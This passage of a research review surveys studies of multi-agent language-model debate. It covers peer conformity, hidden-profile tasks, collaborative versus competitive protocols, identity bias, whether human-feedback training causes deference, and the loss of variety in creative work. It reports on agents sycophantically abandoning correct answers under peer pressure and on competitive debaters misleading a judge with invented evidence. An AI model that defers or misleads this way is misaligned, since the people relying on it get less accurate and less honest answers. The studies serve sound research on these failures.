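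Debate made the agents' answers more alike but not much more accurate. As in the three-agent example, agents that had talked were more often wrong together, so they gained less from voting. On GSM-Hard, Qwen's debating agents were individually a little more accurate than its solitary ones, at 56.1% against 54.0%, but voting added only 2.7 points to the debaters' score, compared with 7.0 for the solitary agents, and the debaters finished behind. Llama's debating agents also started ahead, at 36.9% against 32.2%, and finished behind after voting added 2.4 points to their score and 8.8 to the solitary agents' score.

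Bertalanič and Fortuna divide the failures of debate into three types. One is sycophantic conformity, in which agents adopt the most common answer among their peers. They report rates as high as 85.5%, but their measure appears to count every agent whose answer matches the most common one, including agents that held it from the start. The comparison with solitary agents is better evidence. On GSM-Hard, 83.5% of a Qwen team gave the same answer after debating, compared with 73.0% after working alone.

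Contextual fragility occurs when reading other agents' reasoning makes an agent abandon a correct answer. It was most extreme in Ministral, whose debating agents on GSM-Hard gave up correct answers 70.0% of the time and corrected wrong ones 10.7% of the time. There were 100 runs in which solitary revision found the right answer and debate didn't, and in 56 of them a majority of the debating team had been right at the start. Ministral also did badly after reading about unrelated problems, so part of the decline came from having more text to process. Reading its peers' reasoning about the actual problem lowered its score by a further 10.6 points.

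Ministral's results on MMLU-Hard show that a limit on reply length can be mistaken for a failure of reasoning. When Bertalanič and Fortuna capped replies at 350 tokens, debate trailed solitary revision by 26.3 points, because 82.2% of the debaters' final replies were cut off before stating an answer. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, the gap shrank to 3.3 points.

Their third type, consensus collapse, occurs when at least one agent gives the correct answer but the group votes for another. Ministral lost 32.3 points this way on GSM-Hard. The measure is less informative on multiple-choice questions, since at least one of ten agents guessing randomly among four options would be right 94% of the time. Votes can also discard correct answers when agents haven't talked. On MMLU-Hard, the loss was larger after solitary revision than after debate for all three models, at 41.7 points against 24.3 for Llama.

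Debate still scored below solitary revision when Bertalanič and Fortuna showed each agent two peers instead of nine, and when they used a larger Qwen model, which scored 58.6% after debating and 63.0% after revising alone on GSM-Hard. Debate did best with a version of Qwen trained to reason at length before answering, which scored 90.0% on MMLU-Hard with debate, 87.0% with solitary revision and 86.0% with a plain vote, though on only 100 questions. The alternative that used the least text was a single ordinary Qwen agent allowed to write more and told to check its work. It scored 66.7% on MMLU-Hard, 6 points more than the ten debaters, with about one twenty-eighth of the text.

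### When each agent has only part of the facts

The agents in these experiments could learn little from one another because they were copies of one model reading the same question. Discussion should help more when each agent knows something that the others don't. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested this in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* with hidden profiles, the kind of task Stasser and Titus gave to students in 1985. The agents aren't told that their information differs. The facts they all share favour a wrong option, and the right one becomes clear only when each agent adds the facts only it has.

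In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate people. All of them know that West City has well-supplied hotels and lies across a bridge, and that East Town has shelter and volunteers and lies beyond a tunnel. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, where the only shelter is a school without much privacy. From this shared information, North Hill looks like the worst choice. But one agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a massive fire has blocked the truck. None of these facts rules out a route by itself, but the first two together rule out the bridge and the last two rule out the tunnel, so the only remaining option is North Hill, by its driveway.

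The design separates the group's failure from the weaknesses of its members. An agent with all the facts can usually solve the task, so a group that fails does not fail for lack of reasoning ability. The group also can't rely on one member to solve the task, because an agent usually can't do so with only its own facts. Voting before the discussion doesn't help, because the agents have all been steered towards the wrong options. To succeed, they have to share their facts in the discussion.

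Li and colleagues ran 15 models on 65 such tasks. Groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time. The best group, made up of copies of Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored 67.1%, compared with 98.1% for one fully informed copy. Models that did well on their own did not reliably do well in a group.

Discussion still improved accuracy, and the models' failure was that they recovered so little of the information they collectively held. On the three tasks that Li and colleagues wrote, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered correctly 0.8% of the time before discussion and 23.3% afterwards. Human groups improved from 12.5% to 38.5%, and people with all the facts scored 60.4%.

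In a further experiment, Li and colleagues made every agent state all its facts in its first message. On a set of 18 tasks, scores rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 groups and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash groups. The agents could usually combine the facts once they had them, but had failed to bring them up. In weaker groups, an agent would agree on East Town before anyone had mentioned the fire.

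On the three original tasks, warning GPT-4.1 agents that their information might differ raised their score from 23.3% to 36.7%, and instructing them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Telling one of the four agents to dissent raised it to 49.2%, but the same change lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's score from 88.9% to 30.6%. Apparently, the Gemini agents were already sharing their facts on these tasks, and the dissenting agent interfered with this.

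The agents did much better when they followed a short script. For two rounds, each agent had to share one or two facts relevant to the decision and give one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summed up the evidence and voted. On the 18 tasks, GPT-4.1 rose from 3.7% to 80.0% and Gemini-2.5-Flash from 17.3% to 72.7%, although nothing in the script indicated that the agents had different facts.

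Li and colleagues also report that larger groups do worse. Discussion improved scores by 34.8 points with three agents and by 0.6 with seven. But each group size had its own tasks, with only five for seven agents, so the difference in tasks may explain the result just as well as group size. Most of the benchmark also depends on GPT-4.1, which wrote 200 candidate tasks. Li and colleagues kept the 57 that its agents could solve with all the facts but not with only some of them. But most of the other 14 models, which had no part in the selection, also did far worse in groups than alone.

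### Competing, agreeing and collaborating

Models from different companies are a little like agents with a hidden profile, since their training has left them with different knowledge and blind spots. Chen and colleagues start from this comparison in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* and argue that debate has done badly because its usual rules waste those differences. In their main test, models judge whether a text written by GPT-4 contains an error. The test covers made-up mathematics problems, checks of factual claims, and judgements about whether a question can be answered.

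They first calculated what two models could achieve with perfect pooling, meaning that the pair gets the right answer whenever either model had it at the start. Depending on the pair and the task, this would remove 18% to 77% of the better model's errors. The calculation exaggerates how much unused knowledge the models have. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right, so perfect pooling requires a judge that settles every disagreement correctly. If two coins answered such questions, each would be wrong half the time and both would be wrong a quarter of the time, so perfect pooling would remove 50% of one coin's errors even though coin flips involve no knowledge. The range measures how rarely the models make the same mistake, and it is an upper limit that no real judge is likely to reach.

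Chen and colleagues then consider what debaters gain from their messages under different rules. In a competitive debate, a debater succeeds if the judge takes its side, whether or not that side is right. Sending a message doesn't itself affect a debater's payoff, and nobody has to tell the truth, so economists would call this a cheap-talk game. Such games have an outcome in which the judge ignores the messages because they are uninformative, and the debaters have no reason to make them informative because the judge ignores them. The competitive incentive alone therefore doesn't guarantee a better decision than the judge would make without a debate. An ideal judge would do no worse with the debate than without it, but a real one can be misled by confident claims and invented evidence and make a worse decision.

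Agents that aim for consensus have no reason to mislead anyone, but they gain by dropping any point they can't agree on, including an objection from the only agent that has noticed an error.

In their collaborative protocol, two models debate only if their initial answers differ. Each defends its own answer, but both are prompted to seek the truth together and to supply what the other has missed. Each debater proposes a few checks that would settle the question and backs its claims with quotations, which a program compares with the original text. It also concedes the opponent's best point, names a weakness in its own case and states its confidence. A judge then reads the whole exchange.

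Chen and colleagues prove that collaboration is at least as good as consensus-seeking, and consensus-seeking at least as good as competition. This ranking depends partly on their definitions, because they judge competition by its worst possible outcome and the other two by their best. They also assume that collaborating debaters want to inform the judge, whereas in the experiments the debaters are only prompted to do so. The comparison therefore rests on the experimental results.

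For these they use the F2 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that were justified, and gives more importance to finding errors. The averages over ten runs, with the first model in each pair also acting as judge, were:

| Pair | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
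| Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Competition did badly every time. Collaboration beat consensus-seeking by 0.6 to 2.6 points, and beat the better single model by 2.1 and 2.6 points where the two debaters were about equally good. GPT-4o-mini did better alone than with a much weaker partner or a copy of itself. In a separate run, debate between two copies scored 80.9, compared with 82.2 for a single copy. Even under their best protocol, Chen and colleagues found no gain from debate between identical agents, which agrees with the sceptics' view.

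Using more tokens doesn't explain the gain. At about 14,700 tokens per question, the collaborative pair beat a vote over 14 answers from either model alone. A vote over answers from both models levelled off at about 82, even with 28 answers.

The score itself is a more serious problem. About 62% of the texts in the test contain an error. A program that flagged every text would find all the errors, with 62% of its alarms justified, and its F2 score would be

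$$\frac{5\times 0.62\times 1}{4\times 0.62+1}\approx 0.89,$$

or 89 on the scale of the table. That is higher than any model or protocol in it. A gain of two points could therefore mean that the collaborating debaters raised more alarms, and not that they judged better. The low scores for competition are open to the same doubt, since Chen and colleagues report that it sharply reduced the share of errors found.

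Their safety test has a similar weakness. The collaborative pair complied with at most 0.3% of harmful requests and single models with 10% to 32%, but a system that refused everything would have scored zero. On 30 competition mathematics problems, which have no such shortcut, the collaborative pair solved 6 with sixteen model calls. The better single model solved 4 and the consensus-seeking pair 2. With four or eight calls, the collaborative pair solved 3, one fewer than the better single model.

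## Why agents in a debate give up correct answers

In *The Cost of Consensus*, debating Ministral agents gave up most of their correct answers on one test, and milder losses are common. These losses are easy to count by comparing each agent's answers before and after it reads its peers' responses, but it is harder to find out why an agent switched. It may have deferred to a peer, been misled by a bad argument, or switched only because models often give different answers when asked the same question twice.

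### Adding a weaker agent

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, measured the losses in groups of three that mixed strong and weak models. On its own, GPT-4o-mini answered 82.6% of MMLU questions correctly, Llama-3.1-8B 55.6% and Mistral-7B 34.0%. The other tests were CommonSenseQA, which asks multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The agents answered, revised twice after reading one another's reasoning, and voted. These are some of the scores for a vote on their first answers and a vote on their last:

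| Group | CommonSenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| 2 GPT-4o-mini, 1 Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| 1 GPT-4o-mini, 2 Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| 3 Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |

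Wynn and colleagues tried ten mixes of models on the three tests, and debate lowered the score in 21 of the 30 cases, including all ten on CommonSenseQA. Many of the differences are small. Each figure averages five runs of 100 questions and has a standard error of up to four points.

Replacing one of three Llama agents with Mistral roughly doubled the drop in score from debating on every test. Mistral's poor initial vote lowers the group's score before the debate, but it can't explain why the score then falls further. On MMLU, the group of two Llamas and one Mistral finished 12 points below a single Llama. GPT-4o-mini agents were less vulnerable, with losses about the size of the standard errors when the group included a Mistral. Llama agents gained on MMLU and GSM8K from having a GPT-4o-mini in the group, but GPT-4o-mini alone would still have scored higher.

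Wynn and colleagues found the same pattern in individual agents, more of which switched from right to wrong than from wrong to right. This can happen even when agents are more likely to correct a wrong answer than to give up a right one, if most of them start out right. Suppose that 80 of 100 agents are right and each gives up its answer with probability 0.1, while each of the 20 wrong agents corrects itself with probability 0.3. On average, the group loses 8 right answers and gains 6.

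An agent was most likely to drop a correct answer when no peer shared it, and became less likely to do so as more peers agreed with it. Wynn and colleagues take this as evidence of social influence. But an agent whose answer no peer shared may have been less sure of it to begin with, and the experiment has no condition in which agents reconsider without seeing their peers' answers.

Small payments for correct answers reduce partisan responses in political surveys. To test whether a similar incentive would make agents care more about being right, the agents were told that each correct answer would earn a payoff and that their goal was to maximise it. Changes from correct to incorrect answers did not become noticeably rarer, and in many cases they became more frequent. The payoff was only described in the prompt, so the result is little guide to the effect of real incentives, such as training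 that rewards accuracy.

Debate can also lower accuracy when models grade answers instead of producing them. In *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), small models judged whether a student's solution was correct and then criticised one another's verdicts. Their accuracy fell in every configuration tested.

### Deference to a label

An agent that is unsure of its answer may have good reason to switch to a peer's. Choi and colleagues tried to separate this doubt from deference to the peer by comparing conformity (an agent switching to the peer's answer after a disagreement) with obstinacy (an agent repeating its own answer).

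To explain the gap between the two, they modify the belief-weight model from *Debate or Vote*, in which every answer an agent reads adds the same weight. In the new version, the agent adds $w_{\text{self}}$ for its own answer and $w_{\text{peer}}$ for its peer's. Let $a_{\text{self}}$ and $a_{\text{peer}}$ be the weights on the two answers before the update, and $T$ the total weight on all answers after it. Then

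$$\text{conformity}=\frac{a_{\text{peer}}+w_{\text{peer}}}{T},\qquad \text{obstinacy}=\frac{a_{\text{self}}+w_{\text{self}}}{T},$$

and the gap between them is

$$\frac{a_{\text{peer}}-a_{\text{self}}}{T}+\frac{w_{\text{peer}}-w_{\text{self}}}{T}.$$

The first fraction is the difference in belief, which depends on how plausible the agent already found each answer. The second is the identity bias, which depends only on who gave the answer.

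An agent might favour its own answer 3 to 1 but give its peer weight 4 and itself weight 1. After the update, its own answer has weight 3 + 1 = 4 and the peer's has 1 + 4 = 5, out of a total of 9. The agent is now more likely to give the peer's answer (conformity, 5/9) than to keep its own (obstinacy, 4/9). The gap of 1/9 is the sum of the difference in belief, (1 − 3)/9 = −2/9, and the identity bias, (4 − 1)/9 = 3/9. If the agent had divided the same five units of new weight equally, it would have kept its own answer with probability 5.5/9, or 61%.

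To make agents give equal weight to their own answer and a peer's, Choi and colleagues removed the labels showing whose answer was whose and presented the two in random order. They ran groups of five identical agents, each of which saw one peer's answer. On 272 professional medicine questions from MMLU, Qwen-32B with labels adopted the peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements and kept its own in 19.2%. Without labels, the figures were 51.2% and 48.8%. Labels made agents more likely to adopt the peer's answer in 18 of the 20 combinations of five models and four tests, and both exceptions involved Mistral.

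However, the design made a gap near zero almost inevitable. The agents are copies of one model, so without labels, the agent that wrote the first answer and the agent that wrote the second are in the same position. Whatever rule the model uses to choose between the answers, it will pick the agent's own about as often as the peer's. For example, a model that always chose the longer answer would also show no gap. The experiment therefore doesn't show that agents without labels judge the arguments on their merits.

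In one transcript, a Llama agent changed its answer even though its reasoning still led to the original one. The question was why a baby who had recently had a gut infection still had diarrhoea. The agent first chose option B, a temporary shortage of the enzyme that digests milk sugar. Its peer had also blamed milk sugar but had chosen option A, fructose intolerance. The agent repeated its reasoning, reached B again, mentioned the other agent's opinion and answered A. In the version without labels, it compared the two explanations and kept B.

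Choi and colleagues report that removing the labels left accuracy largely unchanged in the three models they checked. This is a little surprising, because the labels did more harm than good in individual disagreements. When Qwen-32B was right and its peer wrong, removing the labels cut the rate of switching to a wrong answer by 64.3%. When Qwen-32B was wrong and its peer right, removing them cut the rate of correction by only 14.9%. One possible reason accuracy changed so little is that copies of the same model often agree, and the labels matter only when they don't. In the mathematical model, anonymity has no effect on average accuracy, because the expected belief of identical agents stays constant for any pair of weights.

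### Changes that agents would have made alone

These experiments still do not show how many answers would have changed without any peer. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured this with five GPT-4o agents on 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They selected questions on which the agents disagreed and had every agent answer again under three separate conditions, starting from the same first answer each time. This gave 5,200 cases, one for each agent and question:

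| What the agent saw besides its first answer | Cases in which it changed its answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing from its peers | 36.98% |
| Its peers' answers | 46.85% |
| Its peers' answers and reasoning | 50.56% |

Agents thus changed more than a third of their answers with no peer involved. To isolate the influence of peers, Hao and colleagues took the 3,277 cases in which the agent had kept its answer when reconsidering alone. In 960 of them (29.30%), the agent switched to a peer's answer after seeing its peers' answers but not their reasoning. The switch corrected an error in 349 cases, introduced one in 295, and replaced one wrong answer with another in 316.

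Even some of these 960 switches may be due to chance. The agents ran at temperature 0, yet when Hao and colleagues sent GPT-4o the same question three times on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, 22.4% of pairs of answers differed. An agent that kept its answer when working alone might therefore have changed it on another try. Repeating the solitary condition would show how often this happens. The wording of the instruction also affects how often agents switch. On GPQA, they changed 8.8% of their answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider.

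In Hao and colleagues' study, peers corrected more answers than they spoiled, the opposite of what Wynn and colleagues found. The choice of questions probably explains part of the difference. Hao and colleagues examined only questions that had divided the agents, and only 36.88% of first answers to those were right, so there were more errors to correct. But a wrong agent can copy a right answer only if a peer has one. Of the 1,811 wrong agents that had kept their answers when alone, 49.2% had no peer with the right answer, and only 11.3% faced a correct majority.

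Hao and colleagues compared right agents with wrong agents that had at least one correct peer, adjusting for how many peers supported each agent's first answer. After seeing their peers' answers, the right agents switched to a wrong answer in about 24% of cases, and the wrong agents switched to the right one in about 33%. The agents could therefore tell good answers from bad ones to some extent, but peer support had a far larger effect. A right agent that stood alone against four peers switched to a wrong answer in 68.4% of cases after seeing their answers, and in 95.9% after also reading their reasoning. When three peers supported the right agent, the rates were 6.3% and 6.5%. All these agents had kept their answers when reconsidering alone, so low confidence is a less convincing explanation here than it was for Wynn and colleagues' isolated agents.

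The reasoning made matters worse for isolated agents, which suggests that they were responding to more than the number of votes. In a separate test, Hao and colleagues gave an agent a single invented peer with a wrong answer and varied the accompanying text:

| Text from the peer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
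| Generic text that doesn't solve the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible but wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The figures show how often each model adopted the wrong answer. They are much higher than they would be in ordinary debates, because Hao and colleagues chose questions on which GPT-4o had proved easy to mislead. All three models were most likely to yield to a wrong argument about the question itself. Only GPT-4o was more likely to yield to generic text than to a bare claim, while DeepSeek was less likely to. The longer texts may also have swayed the models simply by being longer.

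Reading the peers' reasoning did not make the group's majority vote more accurate. On the disputed questions, individual accuracy was 42.17% after solitary reconsideration and 45.87% after reading the peers' reasoning, but over all 4,900 questions, a majority vote scored 77.35% in both cases. 107 groups were right only after debate, and another 107 only after solitary reconsideration. The debate used 57% more tokens.

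Discouraging agents from switching didn't help either. Hao and colleagues predicted which agents were most likely to adopt a peer's answer and gave the top fifth a prompt that encouraged independence. Harmful switches fell by 1.44 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.12, with no detectable change in accuracy. A useful intervention would have to distinguish harmful switches from helpful ones, which can't be done from an agent's susceptibility to its peers.

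Models differ greatly in how often they change their answers when reconsidering alone. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.91% of its disputed answers this way, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.07%. Qwen3-Plus's rate fell to 47.83% when it saw its peers' answers, so peers can also make an unstable agent steadier.

### Errors made and errors repaired

Gains and losses can cancel out in the same way between a group's first vote and its last. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, track both. They ask three copies of a model a multiple-choice question, let them debate for three rounds, and compare the first and last majorities. A collapse turns a right majority into a wrong one, and a correction does the reverse. One set of 200 debates with the model GLM-4.6 came out as follows:

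| | Last majority right | Last majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First majority right | 146 | 6 |
| First majority wrong | 5 | 43 |

Accuracy fell from 76.0% to 75.5%. That half-point change conceals 11 groups whose answers went from right to wrong or back.

In 6,925 debates on MMLU-Pro, Li and colleagues counted 253 collapses, 248 of them in three small models. How often a model revised its answers did not determine how often it lost a correct majority. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at almost the same rate, but Llama lost 8.46% of its correct majorities and Sonnet lost 2.15%.

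Li and colleagues replayed 6,525 of the debates under a rule that kept the first vote regardless of the debate. The rule prevented 251 collapses, nearly all of them, but also lost 804 corrections, which lowered accuracy by 8.48 points. Debate therefore did much better here than in *Debate or Vote*, where the early vote usually beat it.

Part of the advantage may come from ties. When three agents gave three different answers, Li and colleagues used the alphabetically first one as the group's answer. If that answer was wrong and the agents later agreed on the right one, the change counted as a correction, even though no majority had been wrong.

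In a later series, groups without a majority were counted as undecided, which showed how important ties were. Groups using one small reasoning model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, debated 1,324 difficult mathematics problems. Debate turned 72 of 1,037 correct majorities wrong and corrected only 22 of 80 wrong ones. Accuracy still rose from 78.3% to 81.4%, because at least 91 of the 207 groups that began without a majority ended with the correct answer.

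The same series included agents that revised alone for as many rounds. Across 12 combinations of model and test, they scored 1.44 to 4.81 points below debating agents when ties counted as wrong. When tied groups instead received the expected score from choosing at random among their answers, the difference ranged from 1.62 points in favour of debate to 0.38 against it. Much of the benefit of debate therefore came from producing agreement in groups that would otherwise have tied, which a tie-breaking rule could partly do without extra model calls.

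Stopping a debate selectively is more promising than never holding one. In 149 of the 253 collapses, the majority first turned wrong in the first round of discussion. On a separate set of debates with many collapses, Li and colleagues restored the majority's initial answer whenever it changed in that round. This prevented 74 collapses but lost 56 corrections. All the prevented collapses came from four models that collapsed often, and on the other models the rule only lost 7 corrections.

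More reasoning made both collapses and corrections less common. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b moved from low to medium reasoning effort, the share of correct majorities that collapsed fell from 3.1% to 2.2%, and the share of wrong majorities that were corrected fell from 16.0% to 12.2%.

### Whether human feedback causes the deference

Du and colleagues suspected in 2023 that training on human feedback had made their agents agreeable, and Wynn and colleagues mention it as a possible cause of the harmful changes they observed. This training rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. If people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, the model may learn to agree too readily with users, and may then do the same with other agents.

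In *Not Just RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) tested the explanation by comparing models before and after this training. A base model has learned only to predict text, while its instruction-tuned version has also learned from example answers and human feedback. They gave both versions questions along with pre-written responses from other models supporting a wrong answer, and measured how often each version gave up a right one. In 10 of 12 comparisons across four model families, the base model gave up the right answer at least as often as the tuned version.

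This is good evidence that models can show the behaviour without training on human feedback, but weaker evidence about why a tuned model shows it. A base model may repeat an answer that several sources in a text have just given because the text is likely to continue that way, without anything like deference. The comparison also combines the effects of example answers and human feedback, and the examples could reduce the tendency while the feedback increases it. Kumarappan and Mujoo cite a mathematical result by Shapira and colleagues that human feedback amplifies a tendency already present in the base model. The two findings are compatible if other parts of the training more than offset the increase.

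Their other experiments show what made a tuned model give up correct answers. They used 400 humanities questions from MMLU, and kept those that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly with a probability above 0.8 when it saw no other responses. Three persuasive arguments for a wrong answer, presented as anonymous perspectives, changed its answer in 35.75% of cases. A closing line saying that all three agreed raised this to 81.00%. Naming the models that had supposedly written the arguments did not increase the rate further. With named models and the closing line, strong arguments changed the answer in 75.75% of cases and deliberately weak ones in 30.25%.

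Where the arguments appeared had an even larger effect. When Kumarappan and Mujoo presented them as the model's own earlier replies, even the weak ones changed 93.0% of its answers. A general preference for other agents' opinions can't explain this, since the arguments were attributed to the model itself.

To find where the change occurs inside the network, the researchers ran the model on the same question with and without the arguments. They then copied the internal state of one layer from the run without arguments into the run with them, and measured how much of the right answer's probability recovered. Copying the state at layer 18 of 32, or at any later layer, restored 96% of the lost probability. The arguments therefore took effect by the middle of the network, mostly between layers 14 and 18. Further tests suggested that the arguments suppressed patterns the model uses when it answers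 without them, rather than activating a separate mechanism for agreeing.

One dissenting peer that argued for the right answer reduced the rate of harmful changes by 54 to 73 points. The best defensive prompt reduced it by 65 points under the kind of pressure it was written for, but by only 14 to 28 under other kinds. But in a real debate, nobody knows which agent should argue for the right answer, and an agent told to dissent may argue for a wrong one. The experiment also used fixed responses, so the peers could not change their answers.

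### The same discussion with people and with models

People also give up correct answers under pressure from a group, so some of this behaviour might resemble human discussion. Shao compared people and language models by replaying 100 human group discussions with models. The groups had worked on the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle from the 1960s. In a typical version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The solver must choose the cards that would test the rule that every vowel has an even number on its back. The right choice is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people choose A and 4 instead.

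Each agent started with the answer one participant had given before the discussion. Shao used DeepSeek-V4-Flash in two modes, an ordinary chat mode and one that reasons at length. The agents spoke in almost every discussion, whereas about a fifth of the people never wrote a message. A group can't be unanimous if a silent participant's initial answer differs from the others', so the fairest comparison uses the 45 groups where everyone spoke. All members ended with the same answer in 51.1% of the human groups, 85.2% of the chat groups and 95.6% of the reasoning groups. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, but a second one, based on the answers people actually submitted, showed almost the same differences.

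Agents may have abandoned their starting answers more easily because they were given answers that participants had worked out for themselves before the discussion. In the final round, chat agents still gave their assigned answer 34.6% of the time and reasoning agents 17.1%. Running every discussion to its full length made little difference, so the agreement did not result from ending discussions as soon as the agents agreed.

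To check whether the agents were recalling a famous puzzle, Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern" and kept the logic the same. These are the shares of all 100 groups that agreed on a right or a wrong answer:

| Groups | Agreed on the right answer | Agreed on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People, original puzzle | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Chat agents, original puzzle | 54.0% | 32.0% |
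| Chat agents, reworded puzzle | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| Reasoning agents, original puzzle | 84.0% | 12.0% |
| Reasoning agents, reworded puzzle | 24.7% | 74.0% |

The reasoning agents almost always agreed with each other, whether they were right or wrong, so their unanimity was no guide to accuracy. Their errors don't prove that they had memorised the original solution, because the new wording also made the rule less natural.

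When Shao hid the agents' messages from one another on the original puzzle, full agreement fell from 87.0% to 31.0% among chat agents and from 100.0% to 91.0% among reasoning agents. The chat agents therefore agreed mainly because they communicated, while the reasoning agents would mostly have agreed anyway because copies of the same model tended to reach the same answer independently. Shao ran this control only on the original puzzle, so it is unclear whether the reasoning agents' errors on the reworded puzzle also arose before they read each other's messages.

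## Loss of variety when agents generate ideas together

A good group should end up agreeing on a logic puzzle with one right answer, so the unanimity of Shao's agents was a problem only when they were wrong. Research proposals and stories have no single right answer, so if agents' ideas become more alike as they debate them, convergence on the truth can't be the reason. That makes these tasks a good place to look for degeneration-of-thought in groups.

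In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, Nguyen and colleagues tested agents on four tasks: proposing a scientific idea from one keyword, writing an essay on a disputed topic, solving a practical problem with a few household objects, and general creative writing. Each task had 250 to 300 prompts. Five identical agents, running on Qwen3-8B or Gemma-3-12B, answered each prompt and then revised twice after reading one another's answers. Another copy of the model picked the best final answer.

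### Counting different ideas

Nguyen and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many different ideas a set of texts contains. It compares meaning, whereas Liang and colleagues' diversity score compared wording. As in Ji's study, a program turns the texts into numbers, here to calculate how similar each pair is. The table of similarities for $n$ texts, divided by $n$, has $n$ eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1, and the score is

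$$\text{Vendi}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big).$$

Five identical texts score 1 and five unrelated texts score 5. If three texts repeat one idea and the other two repeat an unrelated one, the eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.4 and three zeros, and the score is 1.96, or about two ideas.

The score can describe the five agents' answers within one debate, or the winning answers of five separate debates on the same prompt. Nguyen and colleagues plot the first measure, which falls from round to round, but most of their figures are for the second. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, with quality (out of 100, as scored by a much larger Qwen model) before the slash and variety across separate runs after it:

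| Task | Best of five first answers | One agent revising alone | Debate | Debate with two remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific ideas | 67.2 / 2.58 | 69.7 / 2.59 | 74.0 / 2.47 | 71.5 / 3.04 |
| Essays | 74.2 / 1.54 | 74.7 / 1.58 | 80.6 / 1.47 | 82.8 / 2.24 |
| Household problems | 66.9 / 1.52 | 68.2 / 1.53 | 76.3 / 1.48 | 76.4 / 1.67 |
| Creative writing | 76.5 / 2.21 | 76.6 / 2.25 | 80.2 / 2.21 | 80.4 / 2.68 |

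The best-of-five column is the fairest baseline because that setup has the same number of agents and the same kind of judge but no discussion. Compared with it, debate reduced variety by about 3% on average across both models, with losses from 0% to 8%. "Suppression", the paper's term for this, is a strong word for such a small loss. The loss was larger, at 4% to 13%, with Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model tested. Agents revising alone produced more varied results than debating agents in seven of eight comparisons, so making a second attempt doesn't explain the loss.

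Longer debates lost more variety. On the scientific ideas, variety fell from 2.54 after one round of discussion to 2.47, 2.43, 2.40 and 2.38 after five. On the household problems, it fell from 1.50 to 1.40. Quality rose on both, from 69.9 to 78.0 for the scientific ideas and from 67.5 to 79.4 for the household problems.

The debate prompt probably accounts for some of the convergence. In it, Nguyen and colleagues told agents to criticise the other ideas, "synthesizing their best elements into a stronger concept", and to build their answer on the result. Agents that follow these instructions will produce similar answers whether or not they tend to defer to one another. The researchers report no test without these instructions.

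They also claim to prove that a loss of variety within debates must reduce variety between them. This doesn't follow, because the proof assumes that groups that agree internally will also agree with each other. If five groups each agreed unanimously on a different, unrelated idea, variety would be 1 within each group and 5 between the groups. The assumption may often hold for copies of one model, which tend to produce the same ideas, but it needs to be tested empirically.

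### Two causes and two remedies

Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations for the convergence. In identity drift, agents with identical prompts differ only by chance, so nothing keeps an agent to its original approach once it reads the others' answers. In majority pull, an agent that sees every peer's answer reads the most common idea several times and the unusual one once. Majority pull resembles the conformity that researchers have measured on questions with a right answer.

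To counter identity drift, Nguyen and colleagues gave each agent a way of thinking (analytical, emotional, critical, analogical or practical) and repeated it in every round. Professional roles such as economist or doctor didn't work as well. Agents with these roles started with more varied answers than identical agents, but lost variety about as fast. To counter majority pull, they showed each agent only the two answers least like its own. Used alone, this slowed the loss of variety within a debate more than assigning ways of thinking did.

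Seeing fewer peers may help even when those peers aren't especially different. Ordinary debate scored 2.47 for variety on the scientific ideas. With the ways of thinking in place, agents scored 2.75 when they saw their two most similar peers, 2.88 when they saw two random peers, and 3.04 when they saw the two most distant. The gain over ordinary debate with the most similar peers was therefore about half the gain with the most distant.

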